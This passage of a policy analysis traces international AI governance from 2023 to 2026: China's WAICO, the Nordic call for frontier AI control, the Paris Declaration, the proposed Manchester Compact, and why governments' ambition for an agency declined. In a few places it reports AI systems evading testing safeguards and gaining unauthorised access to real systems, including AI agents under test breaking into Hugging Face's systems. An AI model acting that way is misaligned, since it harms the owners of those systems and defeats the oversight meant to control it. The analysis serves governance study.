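The network has no treaty and no authority over its members. The institutes could supply some of the technical skill for a certification scheme like the one Trager and colleagues proposed, but nobody audits them, and most cannot compel a developer to do anything.

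### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Two agreements on AI are drafted as binding treaties. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, concluded one of them in September 2024, a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention creates no inspectorate and lets members exclude activities that protect national security. According to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by August 2026 and none had ratified it.

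Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the other, a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported that for a year no country formally announced that it would join.

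On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, with Guterres present. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told reporters.

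The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, meaning it is not part of the UN. According to Magliveras, who has gone through the founding agreement article by article, WAICO's four purposes are to make human-centred AI available to all, to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access between countries, and to address risks together. Members would use it to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, to train people, to encourage open-source development, and to coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. It would deal only with civilian AI.

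A Council of all members would make decisions and a Secretariat would carry them out. Two-thirds of the members would have to be present at a meeting, and they should try to reach consensus. If they could not, two-thirds of those voting could decide. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26 present, and 18 votes could then carry a decision, less than half the membership. No country would have a veto or a permanent seat. Members would pay according to the classes that the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, uses for its own budget. Companies and individuals could also contribute if the Council approved and the gift did not distort the organisation's aims. A member could leave after a year's notice.

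The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China became the first when the Standing Committee of its National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November 2026, so two more are needed. Magliveras warns that with only three members, two could hold a meeting, and one of them could decide alone if the other abstained. With 38 signatories, membership is unlikely to stay that small for long, but early decisions, such as the rules of procedure and the budget, shape an organisation.

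WAICO would have a treaty, a secretariat and a budget, as in most of the scholarly designs, but it has no threshold for dangerous models, no inspectors and no penalties. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that joining would not place unnecessary constraints on any country's development of AI. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had recommended an informal organisation in 2018 because they thought states would not accept a formal one with strong powers, but China found that states would accept a formal one if its powers were weak. WAICO also includes only half of Chesterman's bargain, because it offers technology without asking for a promise about dangerous systems in return.

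Magliveras suggests that WAICO might adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to ignore them. The agreement makes this conceivable, since WAICO's functions include coordinating rules and standards, and its members can act by a two-thirds majority. But many members joined for access to technology, which gives them little reason to vote for limits on it. The United States and the European Union's members are also unlikely to follow standards written in Shanghai without them. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. It is better suited to that purpose than to controlling frontier models.

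### "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models"

On 21 September 2026 Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, published a statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), in which they returned to the idea of an agency. Its signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They insisted that AI remain under human direction, oversight and control.

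They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

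The request to explore an institution is cautious, but it goes further than any earlier text backed by as many heads of government. The advisory body had postponed the question of an agency in 2024, and neither the Global Digital Compact nor any summit text had raised it. The first two functions resemble those proposed in 2023 by Ho and colleagues and by Trager and colleagues.

Each function leaves an important question open. Standards could be voluntary, like most existing ones, or a condition for trade, as Trager and colleagues wanted. An institution that enables verification could employ inspectors or only publish methods for national regulators to use. The signatories also did not specify whether verification would apply to states or companies.

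The power to convene states is the most original of the three. Most of the designs set thresholds in FLOP, while the September call refers to capability thresholds, which ministers had taken up in Seoul and then dropped. A capability threshold does not become more lenient as training becomes more efficient, but nobody can apply it until there is a model to test.

Crossing the threshold would lead to a meeting. This is a weaker response than the sanctions or military strike possible under MIRI's agreement, but it could still be useful. If the institution had existed in April 2026, with a threshold for models that can build sophisticated cyberattacks on their own, governments could have met after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. That would have been about five months before a Chinese open-weight model could do the same work. They could have used the time to repair important software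 and discuss whether developers should publish the weights of such models. This would have depended on Anthropic revealing what its model could do, since the call doesn't oblige companies to report to the institution.

At its launch 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had joined, by the count in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries were:

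- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

The Dutch government's version, published a day later, listed 21 countries as signatories, and the statement remained open to others. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

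The signatories therefore govern only part of the small share of AI computing capacity outside the United States and China. They include the Netherlands, which supplies chipmaking equipment, but the call contains no threat to withhold anything.

Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the September call and the WAICO agreement, which is a reason not to treat the two as rival blocs. A country without frontier developers loses little by joining every forum and may gain technology from one and expertise from another.

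### The American response

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the call, that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. He repeated this in February 2026 at the New Delhi summit, whose declaration the United States endorsed.

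The US government has been fairly consistent. It has signed texts that contain only voluntary projects and opposed bodies that might gain a say over American companies, including a panel that only produces a yearly report. It also preferred a domestic arrangement, the agreement that executives signed with Trump that September. An institution like the one the Nordic leaders described would have to start without the United States, where most frontier AI is built.

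China's absence is harder to interpret from the list of names alone. The Chinese government supports a UN role in governing AI, at least in principle, and had just founded an organisation of its own. It may have disliked the idea of verification, or not wanted to endorse a text that European governments had drafted.

### Paris in November

Seven weeks later Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought governments and companies together in Paris. A declaration followed on 9 November, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine states signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign.

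The signatories committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and collecting testing methods in a public repository. They agreed that everyone in the industry should be accountable according to their role, with developers following standards that national authorities set or recognise. They also committed to sharing information about serious incidents and building early warning systems.

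The companies' promises are the most concrete part. Developers would disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and would have ways to shut down "model operations within their control", even during training or internal use. Each company would carry out its own shutdowns, without the drills by regulators that Miotti had wanted in 2023. The shutdown promise does not cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledged that removing a model's safeguards is a risk but did not agree on a remedy.

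The declaration cites the September call but does not repeat its request for an institution. Instead, the signatories recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and limited this to sharing information about incidents. Britain, France and Japan, which had not joined the September call, signed this milder text, so their signatures are weak evidence of support for an agency.

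The published versions differ slightly, which suggests that the wording was still changing on the day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names only six states and says the participants agreed that results were urgent in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds verification to that list, as does the Dutch one. The declaration's commitments do not explain who would verify what. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked teeth.

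### The Manchester Compact

In the week of the September call, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The British government repeated that aim after the Paris meeting, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers signed a statement of intent that included closer dialogue on governing advanced AI. The UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

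On 30 November, Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would seek a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon begin improving itself without human direction.

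The compact is still a proposal, and its effect largely depends on how "independent checks" is interpreted. The phrase could allow a company to hire its own auditor, or it could require an international inspectorate. Using the G20 has a clear advantage over the September call because both the United States and China are members. But the group works by consensus, so either country could keep an institution out of the final text, even though five other member countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) have already asked for one to be explored.

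### Where the texts stand on the scale of ambition

The table uses the same six-step scale as before, from a body that only advises to one with a monopoly on frontier AI. Each text is placed at the highest step that the international body it creates or suggests could reach. Texts that provide for no such body are placed below the scale.

| Date | Text | Who adopted it | International body | Highest step |
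|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | None; support for a research network | Below the scale |
| May 2024 | Seoul statements | Up to 27 countries and the EU | Network of institutes | Advise |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN members | Panel and dialogue | Advise |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries | None | Below the scale |
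| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | UN General Assembly | Panel and dialogue, with detailed mandates | Advise |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | 88 countries and organisations | None with oversight tasks | Below the scale |
| July 2026 | WAICO agreement | 38 countries by November | Council and Secretariat, not yet in force | Set standards |
| September 2026 | *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | An institution for UN members to explore | Audit states |
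| November 2026 | Paris Declaration | Nine countries and nine companies | None; perhaps a mechanism for incidents | Below the scale |
| Proposed for 2027 | Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Not settled | Cannot be placed |

The entry for the September call is the most debatable. The institution would belong a step lower, with WAICO, if enabling verification meant only publishing methods, and a step higher if it meant sending inspectors to companies. The entry also differs from the others because the leaders asked for an institution to be considered but did not agree to create one.

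By October 2023, researchers had proposed international bodies with powers ranging from auditing states to running a monopoly on frontier AI development. Governments first mentioned auditing, the weakest of those powers, almost three years later. No government has signed a text that would let an international body forbid a training run. The United States and China both supported the Bletchley Declaration, the Global Digital Compact and the New Delhi declaration, but none of those texts goes beyond advice.

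## Why government ambition receded between 2023 and 2025

Talk of an agency receded first, and joint work on severe risks receded a little later. No government had promised in 2023 to create an agency. When Guterres set up his High-level Advisory Body in October 2023, its terms of reference allowed it to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new agency, according to an annex to the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity*. In September 2024, its members decided not to recommend one for the time being. The UN created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue instead.

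Governments also scaled back their ambitions at the AI summits, separately from the UN process. Ministers in Seoul agreed in May 2024 to work on thresholds for severe risk, but the Paris summit in February 2025 set none. The Paris outcome and the UN's decision five months earlier may have had different causes, so the dates of both matter in testing the explanations.

Meanwhile, researchers and campaigners became more ambitious. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommended a conditional treaty in March 2025, and MIRI published plans for a global halt that autumn. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, also from 2025, was narrower. It called for the European Union to found an agency that would deal only with catastrophic risks, leaving aside privacy and bias, on which countries disagree.

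Bayer's proposed agency would oversee models through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software send requests to a model on its developer's computers. Developers would have to register the APIs of high-risk models, and the agency could remove an API from the register or revoke a customer's access. This would be far less intrusive than inspecting data centres. But it would not cover downloaded models, and Bayer acknowledges that it also might not cover systems used only inside a company.

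### The change of policy in Washington

JD Vance, the American vice president, announced a new approach at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He told delegates he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but to talk about opportunity, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. The Associated Press (2025) described this warning as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. The summit's statement did not propose an international agency, so Vance was not arguing against one.

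That September, the United States explicitly rejected the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also rejected global governance of AI in general. The UN's transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), shows that he listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he thought endangered progress.

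Kratsios instead offered other countries American technology. The United States would export complete packages of AI hardware and software that allies could use to build their own systems. Chesterman's agency and several later designs would have given countries technology in exchange for accepting limits on dangerous AI. A country that can buy the technology without accepting those limits has less reason to join such an agency.

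This change of policy was probably not the main cause, because the UN's advisers had set aside the idea of an agency four months before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Biden administration was supporting international cooperation on AI at the time. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, led a UN resolution on AI and joined the Council of Europe's treaty, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In December 2024 it made AI a signature event of its Security Council presidency, according to the UN.

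None of those steps would have created an agency, and the Biden administration might have opposed one too. The first Trump administration vetoed even an advisory panel in 2019. The UN's advisers may have assumed that no American government would give an international body power over American companies, but they do not give this as a reason in their report.

American policy explains more of what happened in 2025. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement and stayed away from the launch of the UN dialogue. Even so, the General Assembly had approved the panel and the dialogue by consensus in August, seven months into Trump's term. The United States did not vote against the panel's experts until the following February.

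France, not Washington, chose the subjects of the Paris summit as its host. Belfield lists the five themes as AI for the public good, jobs, culture, trust and security, and global governance. Severe risk was only one part of this broader programme.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

Rivalry between the United States and China cannot alone explain why interest in an agency fell after 2023, unless the rivalry became much worse. It gives both governments good reasons to refuse an agency, because inspectors might learn their companies' secrets and shared technology would help the other side. But the rivalry was already intense when interest was at its height. American controls on chip exports to China began in October 2022, and both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration a year later.

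Governments at the summits never got as far as trying to agree on inspections. None of the resulting texts provided for international inspections or shared access to frontier models, so Washington and Beijing had no such plan to reject. Rivalry would be a more convincing explanation if governments had negotiated over inspections and failed because neither side would open its laboratories.

China declined to sign at Seoul but signed again in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. The United States signed at Seoul and refused in Paris. China may have preferred the Paris text because it had no thresholds for severe risk, or it may have seen an advantage in signing what the Americans would not. The two rivals could still agree on a narrow principle, as Presidents Biden and Xi did in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control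 decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The evidence for rivalry as a cause is stronger after January 2025, when rivalry became one of the reasons for American policy. In Paris, Vance cautioned other countries against working on AI with "hostile foreign adversaries" (Stancy, 2025, *'Deregulatory flavor': JD Vance lays out vision in Paris*). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that China was gaining influence in international bodies, and made countering that influence one of the plan's aims. According to the CSIS analysis, the administration saw global governance as an obstacle in its race with China.

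China supported a central role for the UN. The CSIS analysis also attributes this partly to rivalry, arguing that Beijing saw UN rules as a way to weaken American leadership and win influence. In the September 2025 debate, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, criticised "high fences around a small yard", an apparent reference to the American chip controls. Supporting the UN required little of China, because neither the panel nor the dialogue could inspect a Chinese company.

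Throughout the period, rivalry probably limited what any agency could have done, and it contributed to American hostility in 2025. There is little sign that it caused the UN's decision in 2024. The advisers mentioned "intense geopolitical competition" among the difficulties of governing AI, but only in general terms.

### The companies' position

Altman proposed an American-led forum only in July 2026, so OpenAI's shift away from proposing an authority like the IAEA cannot explain why governments became less ambitious between 2023 and 2025.

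OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill on the safety of frontier models. The governor vetoed it ten days after the UN's advisers published their final report. But a company can oppose a state law because it wants national or international rules instead, so this is weak evidence of how these companies viewed an international agency.

Business groups welcomed the change in American policy after it happened. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called Vance's Paris speech "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI mainly as a safety problem. This shows that many companies liked the new policy, but showing that they brought it about would require evidence of what they had asked officials for beforehand.

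The largest companies did not all agree with the White House. The American government did not attend the launch of the UN dialogue in September 2025, but Microsoft and Meta took part. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for investment to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, while Meta encouraged other governments to follow the American AI Action Plan. Neither position amounted to a request for an agency, but Microsoft's was closer to the UN's priorities than to the White House's.

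Industry executives also sat on the UN's 39-member advisory body, including James Manyika of Google, who co-chaired it, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. These two could not have imposed a conclusion on the other members, though they might have influenced it. The body's terms of reference required it to respect the "prerogatives" of industry as well as those of governments. Private lobbying leaves few public traces, so this explanation is harder to test than the others, and the available evidence supports it only modestly.

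### From catastrophic risk to growth and security

In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of safety testing, points out a similar change in the summits' titles, from the "Safety" summit at Bletchley to the "Action" summit in Paris and the "Impact" summit in New Delhi. The European Union also scaled back a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) treats this as part of the same trend.

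All these changes came after the UN's advisers had decided against an agency, so they could not have caused that decision. A shift of attention could explain it only if the shift began earlier, and there are signs that it did. The Seoul summit of May 2024 put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how technology executives talk about AI, describes this as an early sign of the change that became obvious in Paris. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a memo written before the Paris summit, warned that political attention could wane and the summits' focus could drift.

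The UN's priorities were also broad. Three of the advisers' seven recommendations were meant to widen access to AI and its benefits, and their report deliberately focused on near-term opportunities and risks. For the many countries that had taken no part in earlier AI initiatives, a fund for computing power offered more immediate benefits than an agency to inspect AI companies in California.

Experts were still worried, however. The advisers commissioned a survey of 348 AI specialists from 68 countries, and seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. This makes it unlikely that governments lost interest because specialists had told them the danger was over. The survey does not show support for an agency, though, because the specialists' concerns ranged well beyond catastrophic risk.

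The British government stayed worried about powerful AI without wanting an agency. Its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Security Council in September 2025 that superintelligence was on the horizon and that AI might make new biological weapons accessible to dangerous people. He concluded that the only way forward was "resilience", meaning learning to use the technology and embedding it safely in society. The renamed institute was central to his plan, and he said it had more dedicated researchers than any similar body. Its new name reflected a change of emphasis, but Britain was still researching severe risks.

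### Objections to the model, and lighter substitutes

*Governing AI for Humanity* is the best evidence of why the UN stopped short of an agency, because it gives the advisers' reasons. The report includes objections made by critics of the nuclear comparison, which is consistent with those critics having persuaded the advisers. The advisers made the same points about nuclear materials and the ease of hiding AI weapons as Chesterman had in 2021, although he supported an agency. They added that governments control much of what nuclear energy requires, whereas companies as well as states hold the most powerful AI.

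They also criticized the other usual models. They thought AI needed a more distributed approach than CERN, which brings physicists together for fundamental research. ICAO can rely on a clear line between civilian and military aircraft, which general-purpose AI lacks. They noted that a plan to pool nuclear fuel for peaceful use had not worked as intended.

The advisers also listed three developments that might justify creating an agency: AI that nobody can control or contain, AI that nobody can trace to an owner, and evidence of emerging superintelligence. The first two match Chesterman's red lines. The advisers gave no test for recognising any of the three.

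The advisers left open the possibility of an agency and named six tasks it might have, including setting safety standards, investigating incidents and verifying that states met their obligations. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology and one of the advisers, told reporters that an agency was not needed for now. He added that the report was "not saying that we would never need something like that", according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. The advisers also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear.

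The UN's advisers postponed the agency mainly because they thought large institutions were difficult to build and the risks did not yet justify the effort. They wrote that this judgement would change "if or when risks become more acute". Their terms of reference also favoured smaller reforms by requiring them to use existing bodies rather than duplicate them. The objections to the nuclear model made an agency look harder to design, but did not settle whether the UN should have one.

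Once governments had agreed to create the panel and the dialogue, these bodies may have taken up diplomatic effort that could have gone into something stronger. But many governments did not want even these bodies to be very independent. An early revision of the UN text included an independent committee to help choose the panel's experts and let companies and civil society participate fully in the dialogue. The next revision gave states more control over appointments and limited companies and civil society to a single session, as Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) describes.

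In June 2025 China and the G77, a coalition of developing countries, said they could not support the draft as it stood. They wanted more help for poorer countries and a clearer guarantee that states would remain in charge. Their objections are important evidence that Washington was not solely responsible for the decline in ambition. Governments that objected to independent appointments to an advisory panel would probably have objected more strongly to independent inspectors.

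Supporters of an agency could still treat the panel as a first step, while sceptics doubted that it would lead to anything. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), an article from the conservative American think tank AEI, argued that the UN reaches consensus too slowly for a fast-moving technology, cannot enforce its resolutions and relies heavily on American money. The article raised these objections to the lighter bodies, but they would apply more strongly to a large agency.

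### What changed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), the UN's scientific panel warned on 21 September that safeguards were "unravelling", and on the same day the Nordic leaders published their call for UN members to explore an international institution. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules and had an interest in connecting these events. But the leaders also connected them, citing AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

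Governments were showing interest in an agency in 2026, so a cause that was still present then could not, by itself, have kept them from showing interest earlier.

| | 2023 | September 2024 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' interest in an agency | Guterres and some states favour one | UN advisers postpone it | More than twenty leaders ask UN members to explore one |
| American policy | Open to voluntary cooperation | Open until January 2025, then hostile | Hostile |
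| US–China rivalry | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Leading companies | OpenAI asks for an agency | Divided | OpenAI and Anthropic ask for inspectors |
| Attention to severe risk | High | Lower | High again |
| Lighter UN bodies | None for AI | Agreed, then created | At work |

American opposition had not softened. On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". The Department of Justice would watch AI closely instead, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Leaders elsewhere asked for an institution anyway. American opposition alone therefore cannot explain why so few did so in 2025, though it may explain why the September call asked UN members only to explore one.

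The lighter bodies that had supposedly taken the agency's place did not prevent the revival either. One of them, the panel, issued a warning that gave governments a further reason to consider something stronger. This fits the advisers' original idea that scientific assessment could come first and prepare for later decisions.

The companies' behaviour in 2026 shows the limits of their influence. *Statement* (Brakel, 2026) noted that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed on-site inspectors to test their systems. Both executives also asked the Security Council for international cooperation, but the White House still rejected global regulation. If corporate resistance had been the main obstacle, American policy should have begun to change once two of the leading companies asked for outside checks. The policy might still change, and an inspector whom a company invites is much less of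 a burden than an agency with a right of entry.

Attention to severe risk is the explanation that best fits the three periods. It was high in 2023, after ChatGPT and the open letters, fell as governments turned to growth and access, and rose again after the incidents of 2026. But three periods are a small sample, and the evidence for attention and for ambition comes partly from the same speeches and declarations. For example, a summit text that leaves out catastrophic risk counts as evidence that both were low. Other events in 2026, including the release of models with advanced hacking abilities and appeals from executives to slow down, also make it impossible to tell how much effect the Hugging Face breach would have had on its own.

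### Causes that cannot be separated

Most scholars of the period give several causes for the retreat. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* attributes the turn from safety to opportunity to a combination of technological, commercial and political forces. *Position* concludes that each renaming had its own cause, although all of them moved attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. The CSIS analysis puts more weight on the second Trump administration and describes its rejection of global governance as a sharp break with American policy. That analysis concerns 2025, so it does not conflict with the finding that the UN had set aside the idea of an agency before then.

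Judging by the dates, different causes mattered at different times. In 2024 the UN's advisers thought the risks did not yet justify a large institution, and governments were giving more attention to access and growth. From 2025 American hostility made an agency much less likely, whatever the advisers had concluded. Rivalry with China helped produce that hostility and would have made any strong agency difficult from the start.

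How much each cause contributed is uncertain, because several of them would have produced the same public record. Diplomats would have supported a panel and a dialogue whether they expected an American refusal, doubted that inspectors could verify anything, or cared more about access to computing power. Records of the advisory body's private discussions might show whether its members wanted an agency but thought the United States would block it. Governments' instructions to their negotiators on the Global Digital Compact could show whether any government asked for more than a panel, and who objected.
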